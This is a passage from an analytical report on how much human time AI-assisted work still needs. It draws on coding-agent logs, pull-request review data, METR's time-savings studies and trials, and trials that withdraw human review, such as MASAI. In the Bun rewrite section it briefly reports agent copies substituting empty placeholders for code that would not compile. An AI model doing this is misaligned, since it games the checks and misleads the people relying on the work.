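The number of approvals in a log depends on the product's settings. Claude Code used to require users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so a session with forty actions could produce forty approvals or none, depending on the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans would use an automated check instead. Approvals per session would fall sharply that month even if the work and the model stayed the same.

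Many past approvals may have involved little judgment. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so approving a plan seems to involve more thought. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the check was useless, though. Rejecting 3% of commands could justify the check if those commands would have deleted a database. A log can't show what would have happened without the check.

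#### The tasks people choose to delegate

People give agents the jobs they expect agents to do well. Suppose a firm has 100 hours of programming work, of which 40 hours suit an agent and have an h of 0.1. The other 60 hours would have an h of 0.7, so programmers do that work by hand and it never enters the log. Calculated from the log, h is 0.1 and the ceiling is 10. For all the firm's work, h is (0.4 × 0.1) + (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.46, and the ceiling is about 2.2.

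Failed attempts cause a similar error. If a programmer gives up on the agent and repairs the bug by hand, the log records only a short session with little human effort. In the bug example, if this happened in one task in ten, the average h would rise from 0.25 to at least 0.325, and the ceiling would fall from 4 to about 3.1.

Another omission has the opposite effect, making people look more involved in the agent's work overall than they are. Anthropic's June study covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that runs without a person present are a substantial share of activity.

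The mix of tasks also changes over time. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated market value of the average session's work rose by 27%. A change in interventions per session over those months would therefore partly reflect the change in tasks.

#### Review outside the log

Anthropic warns that when an agent seems to run alone on its API, a person may still review the work later in a system Anthropic can't see. Public pull requests show some of this later review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories (shared stores of code), 61% of which had no recorded review. Other agents did all the reviewing for most of the rest, and people helped review only about 16% of the total. These figures may miss some human review, because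 a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything.

Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents, found a human reviewer on 45.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026. The index is still a preview, and the rate varied from 79.5% for GitHub Copilot to 13.3% for an agent called ZCode. Some of that spread may reflect when people review the code. If a developer works alongside an agent and reads its code before opening the pull request, the public record doesn't show that review.

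#### Checks that people skip

When people skip necessary checks, h looks too low in a log, as it does in a timing study. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves work if the tests are thorough, but otherwise the developers skip checks that the code still needs.

In Baumann and colleagues' logs, some sessions with little human coding seem to fall short of the standard. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved. A scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of this code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. The two groups may have been writing different kinds of software, so the agent didn't necessarily cause the whole difference. If the standard rules out such weaknesses, a person or a program still has to remove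 them. That doesn't have to add much to h, since a program found them and an agent might be able to fix many.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes records of what happened after the agent finished, which most studies of logs lack. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

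The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These figures give a rough upper limit on h. Developers were active on 14.1 days a month before and 15.2 after, and active days per pull request fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.34. If pull requests were equal units of work and the old standard still held, h would be at most about 0.5 and the ceiling at least 2. However, He and colleagues can confidently link only a 1.46-fold gain to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the gain reached all developers at once, and AI may or may not have caused it. The smaller gain puts the limit on h at about 0.7. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the limit might be lower if larger changes would have taken longer by hand.

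The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by half. Whether the old standard held depends on how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. The log entry for an approval without comment is the same whether the reviewer read the change and found nothing wrong or, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts for overloaded reviewers, clicked a button to clear the queue.

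If automated review now catches what people used to catch, h fell. Otherwise, the company lowered its standard and hasn't yet seen the results. The steady rate of reversals is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence against slow damage, because developers rarely reverse a change for being hard to maintain, and some defects take longer than a few months to surface.

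The choice of tasks also matters. At this company, starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase was not statistically significant. A firm with mostly old code would be unwise to borrow an estimate of h from this company's new projects.

### The Bun rewrite

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a striking case of an agent working with little supervision. In 11 days, the agent converted the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied the model.

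Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults. When something kept going wrong, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, some copies were substituting empty placeholders for code that wouldn't compile. Sumner added one rule for the reviewing copies, and after a few hours the substitutions stopped.

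Sumner read a lot of the code, but nobody could have read all million new lines in 11 days, so he relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks. All the tests passed before the merge. The team later found and fixed 19 bugs the rewrite had introduced.

The project's records show the hour of every change the agents made, but not how many hours Sumner worked. Sumner reports monitoring the agents "for most of those 11 days", which could mean anywhere from two to fourteen hours a day. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the job by hand, or roughly 5,400 hours at 1,800 hours per engineer per year. Nobody had done it by hand, and Sumner says the team never would have, because it would have meant a year without other improvements.

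The table shows how much the missing figures matter. It includes a lower guess of one engineer-year for the work by hand. It also includes a hypothetical 400 hours of work by the team after the merge, because the team fixed the faults and went through 11 rounds of automated security review.

| Human time on the rewrite | h if 5,400 hours by hand | Ceiling | h if 1,800 hours by hand | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
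| Planning and 2 hours a day (25 hours) | 0.005 | 216 | 0.014 | 72 |
| Planning and 8 hours a day (91 hours) | 0.017 | 59 | 0.051 | 20 |
| 8 hours a day and 400 hours afterwards (491 hours) | 0.091 | 11 | 0.27 | 3.7 |

Even the highest of these values leaves nearly three-quarters of the old work to software, which is good evidence that h can be low for this kind of job. But the job was unusually well suited to an agent. People had already written tests that defined correct behaviour, as in the protocol change that Mathews described, and the agent also had an old program to copy. A new product would have neither, so someone would have to decide what it should do before an agent could get it right or wrong.

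## Estimating time saved from transcripts, surveys and randomised trials

Sumner could only guess how long the Bun rewrite would have taken by hand, and most logs don't show how long a task would have taken without AI either. To estimate the time saved, researchers have had a language model estimate the unaided time from the transcript, asked workers how much AI helps them, and had people do some of their tasks without AI.

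### The time savings factor

In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial run of the transcript method on its own staff. The method produces a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / human time spent with AI

A job that would take four hours by hand and takes one hour of a person's time with AI has a factor of 4. The inverse, 0.25, would equal h if both times were accurate, the result met the old standard, and the person spent no more time than the job needed.

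METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. It measured human time by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and adding up those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person had several sessions open.

This rule is simple but crude. Suppose someone types a message at 10:02, reads code until 10:28 and then types another. They have paid attention for 26 minutes, but the rule counts two 10-minute windows, or 20 minutes. It would also count 20 minutes if they had gone for coffee between the two messages.

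For the time without AI, METR had GPT-4o summarise what the agent had done and GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output. METR told GPT-5 to count no time for failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing bugs that the agent had introduced. The person's time on those things still counted as time spent with AI, so a failed session correctly lowered the factor.

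METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one judged another eight from the finished work. GPT-5 was good at distinguishing long tasks from short ones, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones on a logarithmic scale. It was much less reliable about how long each task was, usually coming within a factor of two to three of the human estimate.

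An error of that size matters a lot for h. If GPT-5 estimates four hours for a task that took a person one hour with AI, a threefold error either way means the true factor could be between 1.3 and 12, and h between 0.08 and 0.75. Some of these errors cancel over a month of work, but a general tendency to overestimate would not, and GPT-5's estimate was higher than the human's in most of the 34 cases.

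### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR treats each factor as a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made that person, partly because GPT-5's guesses were high but also for other reasons.

People do some tasks only because AI has made them quick. For one staff member, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time in the validation sample. If those tasks had no value, a time-savings factor of 4 would mean only 2.1 times as much useful work per hour.

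Like other logs, the transcripts also leave out the work people don't expect AI to speed up. And METR's staff tend to specialise, so they would often have been faster than the generic engineer assumed in GPT-5's estimates. When METR asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made their day's work, every answer was below the factor calculated from the transcripts.

The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may well save time, but it may also lead people to take on tasks that matter less.

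The factor is only a soft upper bound on the overall gain from AI, because some errors can make it too low. For example, someone who gained even more from AI outside Claude Code, such as in a chat window, could have an overall gain above the factor. METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

The factor also covers only the person typing, and a transcript would not show the extra time other people may spend reviewing the result. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI for coding. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to the firms' software output. When firms used agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

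Epoch AI adapted the method to public code, using 7,524 pull requests from the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It focused on 41 core contributors and had three models estimate how long each change would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the days on which these people contributed in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of unaided work, up from 1% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

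The three models ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But for the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Exposure ratings have the same weakness.

### Why the same factor gives both 2.5 and 1.6

METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. If the speedup factor is 4 for coding and 1 for meetings, the researcher completes 4 × 4 = 16 hours' worth of coding and 4 hours' worth of meetings. That makes 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, a 2.5-fold gain.

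Under Amdahl's law, the result is different for someone who spent half the day coding before AI arrived and still has the same tasks to do. Coding now takes one hour instead of four, and meetings still take four, so the day's work takes five hours instead of eight, a 1.6x speedup.

Both calculations are correct, but they cover different sets of tasks. The first researcher's work would take 20 hours by hand, 16 of them (80%) spent coding, while coding was only 50% of the second researcher's work. Gustafson's argument about bigger computers relies on the same distinction.

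METR (2026) calls these two measures uplift on new tasks (2.5 here) and uplift on old tasks (1.6). Uplift in value, the factor by which AI raises the worth of what a person produces, lies between them. It depends on how useful the extra code is without extra meetings. METR's illustrations use the simple assumption that value equals the square root of the product of the two kinds of work, here coding and meetings. Four times as much coding with the same amount of meetings would then double the value.

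The table applies this assumption to someone who divides the day equally between coding and other work, both before and after AI.

| Speedup on coding | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| 13 | 1.86 | 3.61 | 7.0 |
| No limit | 2.00 | No limit | No limit |

The three measures are close at small speedups and diverge as the speedup grows. The column for old tasks is the right one for h, because h describes a fixed piece of work. At a speedup of 4, people still spend 0.625 of the old time. Inverting the 2.5 would give 0.4, which is the human time for a different workflow with four times as much coding.

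Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that uplift in value always lies between the other two if people divide their time to produce the most value and if doubling every kind of work doubles that value. People who misjudge how much AI helps won't divide their time that way, and METR warns that the order could then reverse.

The time AI saves on new tasks overstates their value most for what Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks, which people take on in large numbers only once AI has made them quick. One of the two began building personal apps when a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months and now took minutes. But this person had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth months of work.

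### From conversations to national productivity

In November 2025, Anthropic used a similar method to estimate what AI could do for the whole US economy. It had Claude estimate, from 100,000 conversations with the Claude.ai chatbot, how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

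To turn task savings into a national figure, Anthropic used Hulten's theorem, which weights the logarithm of each task's speedup by the task's share of the economy. According to METR's summary, Claude's regular uses covered about 11% of work by wages, so a fivefold speedup gives a total gain of roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or 0.18. Spread over ten years, that adds 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which would about double the recent rate. Because the calculation assumes that every US employer adopts AI within the decade and that models never improve, Anthropic presents it as an exercise rather than a prediction.

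With the same two inputs and a fixed set of tasks, Amdahl's law gives 1/(0.89 + 0.11/5) = 1.10, a total gain of about 10%. The logarithm gives a larger gain because it assumes that people do more of the tasks that become faster.

Anthropic's estimate also leaves out the time people spend checking or finishing the work outside the conversation. A 90-minute task cut by 80% takes 18 minutes. If the person then spends another 18 minutes checking the answer, the saving drops to 60% and the speedup halves from 5x to 2.5x.

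Claude's time estimates were also rough. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, giving Claude only each task's title and description. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for developers who knew the project. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

#### Failures and bottlenecks

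Anthropic revised the figure in January 2026, using a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from its API. It adjusted for Claude's failures and, separately, for bottlenecks, which it represented with a low elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. The original estimate assumed an elasticity of 1.

| Assumptions | Claude.ai | API |
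|---|---|---|
| No failures, elasticity of 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottlenecks (elasticity of 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| No failures, easy substitution (elasticity of 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The figures are percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The largest is more than four times the smallest, although the estimated speedups on individual tasks are the same in every row.

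Anthropic's estimate may allow too little for failures. It multiplied the logarithm of each task's speedup by the chance that Claude succeeds, so a fivefold speedup with a two-thirds chance of success becomes about 2.9. But if someone spends 18 minutes with Claude on a 90-minute task, and a third of the time has to discard the result and do the whole task by hand, the average time is 18 + 30 = 48 minutes and the speedup is only about 1.9. Anthropic's method fits better if people know in advance which parts of a task Claude will do well and use it only for those.

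The result also depends on which tasks Anthropic counted. It included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, and chose that cutoff because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year.

METR also objects that Anthropic applied the speedup from the conversations to whole tasks in the O*NET database. A single task, such as preparing reports and memos, covers many different jobs. People probably bring Claude the memos it can write quickly and write the awkward ones themselves. If so, a fivefold speedup on the memos in the transcripts could mean only a small saving across all memos.

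Anthropic has since applied conversation data to science. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), Anthropic estimated in November 2026 that AI, if fully used, could replace 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. If people did the remaining work at their old speed, the median study would go 1.6 times as fast, with a range of about 1.4 to 2.1.

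### What workers report

Workers know things that a transcript doesn't show, such as how long they spent checking a result and whether they would otherwise have done the task. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work.

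Subtracting one of these shares from 1 is not a reliable way to estimate h. If all the work that involved Claude were automated, h would be 0.41 and the speedup ceiling would be 2.4. If only fully delegated work were automated, h would be at least 0.8 and the ceiling at most 1.25, which is less than the 1.5 that staff said they had already reached. Staff's answers about delegation and speedup are compatible because people also save time on tasks that they can't hand over completely. For an overall gain of 1.5, the 59% of work that involved Claude would only have to go about 2.3 times as fast.

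Staff estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, so some of the 50% may reflect extra tasks of lower value. Some reported spending much more time on tasks with Claude, often because they had to clean up its code. The survey wasn't anonymous, and all respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, which may have encouraged favourable answers. The models have improved a great deal since the survey.

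METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate value from speed. It asked them how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, while the median answer for speed was 3. We would expect a gap in that direction if people were using AI for many quick tasks of modest value.

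METR doubts that even the value answers are right. It worded two questions so that their answers should match, but they didn't. About 2% of the people it emailed replied. Of the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more, two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own employees, who knew about its earlier research on such mistakes, reported the lowest gains of any group.

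Despite these problems, surveys are cheap and can cover work that leaves no transcript. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used employee surveys as one of several sources when it assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026.

Respondents to METR's survey also estimated AI's effect a year earlier, and their median estimate was that it had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025. A randomised trial that METR was running that month produced very different results.

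### The early-2025 trial

METR ran the trial between February and June 2025. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well. They described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't save the easy tasks for AI. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%.

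Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, an error of about 40 percentage points.

The developers in the trial spent 1.19 times as much time with AI as without it, but h can't exceed 1, because they could always have worked by hand. The extra 19% suggests that prompting, waiting and correcting took more time than the tools saved. The result is weak evidence of what developers could do with today's models, which are far more capable.

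The developers' mistake about their own speed has more lasting relevance because surveys depend on the same kind of judgment. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, also finds that perceived gains are more positive than objectively measured ones.

However, people sometimes underestimate the time they save, so no standard correction would fix self-reports. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, developers hired through a freelance platform completed a short, standard programming task 56% faster with the tool, but estimated their gain at about 35%. The confidence interval on the measured gain was wide, from 21% to 89%, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

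### Why the follow-up could not give a reliable estimate

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the data covered more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
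| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both follow-up estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the numbers unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI, which is a more basic problem than sample size.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more to refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

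Suppose, for example, that a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.75 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten tasks from 80 hours to 42, or by 48%. If the developer submits only the eight 5-hour tasks, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of just 5%.

Random assignment can't correct this, because developers remove the tasks before METR assigns them. Some developers also didn't finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mainly abandoned the longer tasks, the remaining ones made working without AI look faster than it was.

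TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers held back were more extreme versions of these, the true average was higher. The largest estimated speedup for any developer was 25%, though the highest of many noisy estimates is probably partly due to luck.

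Measuring time also became harder because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited. If someone spends an hour switching between two tasks and records an hour for each, that hour is counted twice. Developers also said that the quality of the finished work sometimes depended on whether they had used AI, so the two groups of tasks didn't always meet the same standard.

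METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it could not say by how much.

One way around the reluctance is to let everyone use AI and vary the model instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speedup of 1.8.

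This design comes closer to the definition of h than the earlier trials did, because the task and the standard are fixed and only human time is counted. On one task with an easily measured result, people using Fable 5 needed about 55% of the time they needed with Opus 4.6. But h can't be calculated for either model, because no group did the task by hand. If people with Opus 4.6 needed 80% of the unaided time, h with Fable 5 would be at most about 0.44. If they needed 40%, it would be at most 0.22.

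## Trials that withdraw human review and check the results

The most direct way to find out whether a workflow needs a human step is to remove it and see whether the results get worse. An insurer could have people sign off a randomly chosen half of its claims and pay the other half without sign-off. If wrong payments were equally rare in both halves, the ten minutes of sign-off in the earlier example would be unnecessary. Timing studies, logs and surveys can't show whether the step is needed, because they only cover work that included it.

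The insurer has to apply the same standard to both halves. Before starting, it has to decide what counts as a wrong payment, how many it will tolerate and how long to wait for complaints. It also has to count the time people later spend repairing mistakes. A signature required by law would still count towards h, even if the trial showed that signing prevents no errors.

### Shadow trials

Paying unchecked claims is risky, so an organisation can first run a shadow trial, in which the system handles real cases alongside people but nobody acts on its answers. It has four steps:

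1. People process each case as usual, without seeing the system's answer. The system works from the same file, with any trace of the person's decision removed, and records an answer and a confidence score.
2. When the two answers differ, experts judge both without knowing which came from the software. They also judge a random sample of the cases where the answers agree, since both could be wrong.
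3. An analyst ranks the cases by the system's confidence, highest first.
4. The analyst works down the ranking and finds the last point at which total errors are still within the limit. The system could take every case above that point, and people would take the rest. The fraction left to people is the deferral rate.

Suppose an insurer does this with 1,000 claims, and the system and the staff disagree on 75. The experts decide that the system was wrong in 40 of these and the staff in 20, and that both answers were acceptable in the other 15. For now, the table counts all 925 matching answers as correct.

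| Claims, ranked by the system's confidence | System errors | Staff errors | Total errors if the system takes these claims and all those above | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 60% |
| 401–600 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 40% |
| 601–800 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 801–900 | 10 | 4 | 26 | 10% |
| 901–1,000 | 22 | 8 | 40 | 0% |

If the system took the first 800 claims, it would make 8 errors and the staff would make 12 on the other 200, for a total of 20, the same as the staff made on their own. So although the system makes twice as many errors as people overall, it could take four-fifths of the claims without increasing the total number of errors. The deferral rate would drop to 10% if the insurer accepted 26 errors, and rise to 40% if it accepted only 18. Plotting the deferral rate against the error limit gives a deferral curve.

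The result depends on how well the confidence scores predict the system's errors. If the scores were no better than random numbers, the system would get about 4 in every 100 claims wrong at every confidence level, compared with 2 in 100 for the staff. Giving it any share of the claims would then add errors, and the insurer could match its old error rate only by deferring every claim to the staff.

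As with Lemonade's case counts, a deferral rate of 20% doesn't mean h is 0.2. If the deferred claims were long ones that made up 40% of the original work, and people did them entirely by hand, h would be 0.4.

The analyst should also choose the cutoff using one batch of claims and test it on another, because a cutoff chosen for its results on one batch will usually do a little worse on the next.

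### How many cases are enough

The system made no errors on its 400 most confident claims, but it might make some on the next 400. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n cases without an error, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 400 claims, that limit is 0.75%.

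The same rule applies to the 925 claims on which the system and the staff agreed. If the experts checked 150 of them and found nothing wrong, as many as 2% of the 925, or about 18, could still be wrong. That is nearly as many as the 20 errors the staff are known to have made. Shared errors don't affect whether the system or the staff looks better, but they matter if the insurer has promised regulators a fixed error rate.

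A trial needs far more cases when errors are rare and costly. The table shows how many error-free cases an organisation would need before it could be 95% confident that errors cost less than $10 per case on average.

| Cost of one error | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

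A single error would raise the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and the organisation would need over 50% more cases to compensate. An office that handles 5,000 cases a year would take six years to collect 30,000, and its software would probably have changed several times by then. So even an error-free shadow trial of ordinary size can't show that review is unnecessary for work where one mistake can cost millions.

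### MASAI: removing the second radiologist

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women.

In the trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to look at the images first and turn the marks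 on at the end. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women didn't. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

The researchers checked safety after about 80,000 women had taken part, and then counted cancers in the whole group. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

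| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, and the rate of false alarms was not significantly higher.

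ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction. That is the best estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the true effect could be zero. The trial's aim was more modest. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and 18% is just inside that limit.

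Even this required a very large trial, because interval cancers are rare. Hernström and colleagues calculated that they needed 100,000 women. With only 1,000 women in each group, they would have expected about two interval cancers per group, too few to compare.

The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, and the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that hasn't spread into surrounding tissue) did not increase, which is somewhat reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. AI-supported reading met the standard for missed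 cancers, but it is still unknown whether it leads to more unnecessary treatment.

#### Was the second reading a habit?

MASAI shows that most mammograms don't need a second radiologist if this AI software is available. It doesn't show that the second reading was unnecessary without AI, because the trial removed a radiologist and added AI at the same time. Separating the two effects would require a third group, in which one radiologist read each mammogram without AI. If that group missed more cancers, it would show that the second reading was necessary but didn't have to be done by a person.

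There is some reason to expect that result, because two radiologists together still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from Germany's screening programme for 2011 to 2016, in which double reading detected only about 70% of cancers.

The trial also couldn't test removing the first reading, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. The number of readings could therefore have fallen by at most about 52%, and it fell by 44%. If all readings take equally long, h for the reading step is at most 0.56, and the ceiling is at least 1.8. Using AI doesn't seem to slow radiologists much. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which readings took 146 seconds without AI and 149 with it. But the examinations that still get two readings may take longer than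 average, and the count of readings excludes the meetings where two radiologists reassess a difficult case.

Other studies suggest that h could be lower. Ridley, in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, describes a simulation in which researchers led by Karin Dembrower applied AI risk scores to past mammograms from more than 7,000 women to see how many could have gone without a radiologist. The method was much like the last two steps of a shadow trial, and the researchers found that the workload would have fallen by more than half. Dembrower then led a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, AI alone did about as well as the two radiologists. But the study didn't fully withdraw human review, because two radiologists still read every mammogram and any examination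 that only the AI flagged went to a conference of radiologists.

Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software diagnosed diabetic eye disease at the clinic and no specialist checked its diagnoses. The software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met targets agreed in advance with the US regulator. By those targets, the specialist's reading wasn't needed, but a clinic that required 95% detection would conclude from the same data that it was.

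Results like these apply to one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so more of those cancers would get two readings under MASAI's rules. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, the ones radiologists had missed.

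### The Remote Labor Index: removing all human help

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) removed people from entire projects, rather than one person from one step as in MASAI. They collected 240 freelance jobs, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan, mostly from professionals who had done them for pay. The jobs had taken a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. An AI agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver the finished work without help. Three evaluators compared it with the professional's version and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

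In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the next-highest score in Anthropic's comparison (*Claude Fable 5.2*).

The rise to 15.8% reflects a better setup for the agents as well as progress in the models. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. This setup is fair for estimating h, which depends on the best the technology can do.

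#### Why a failed project may need only a little human work

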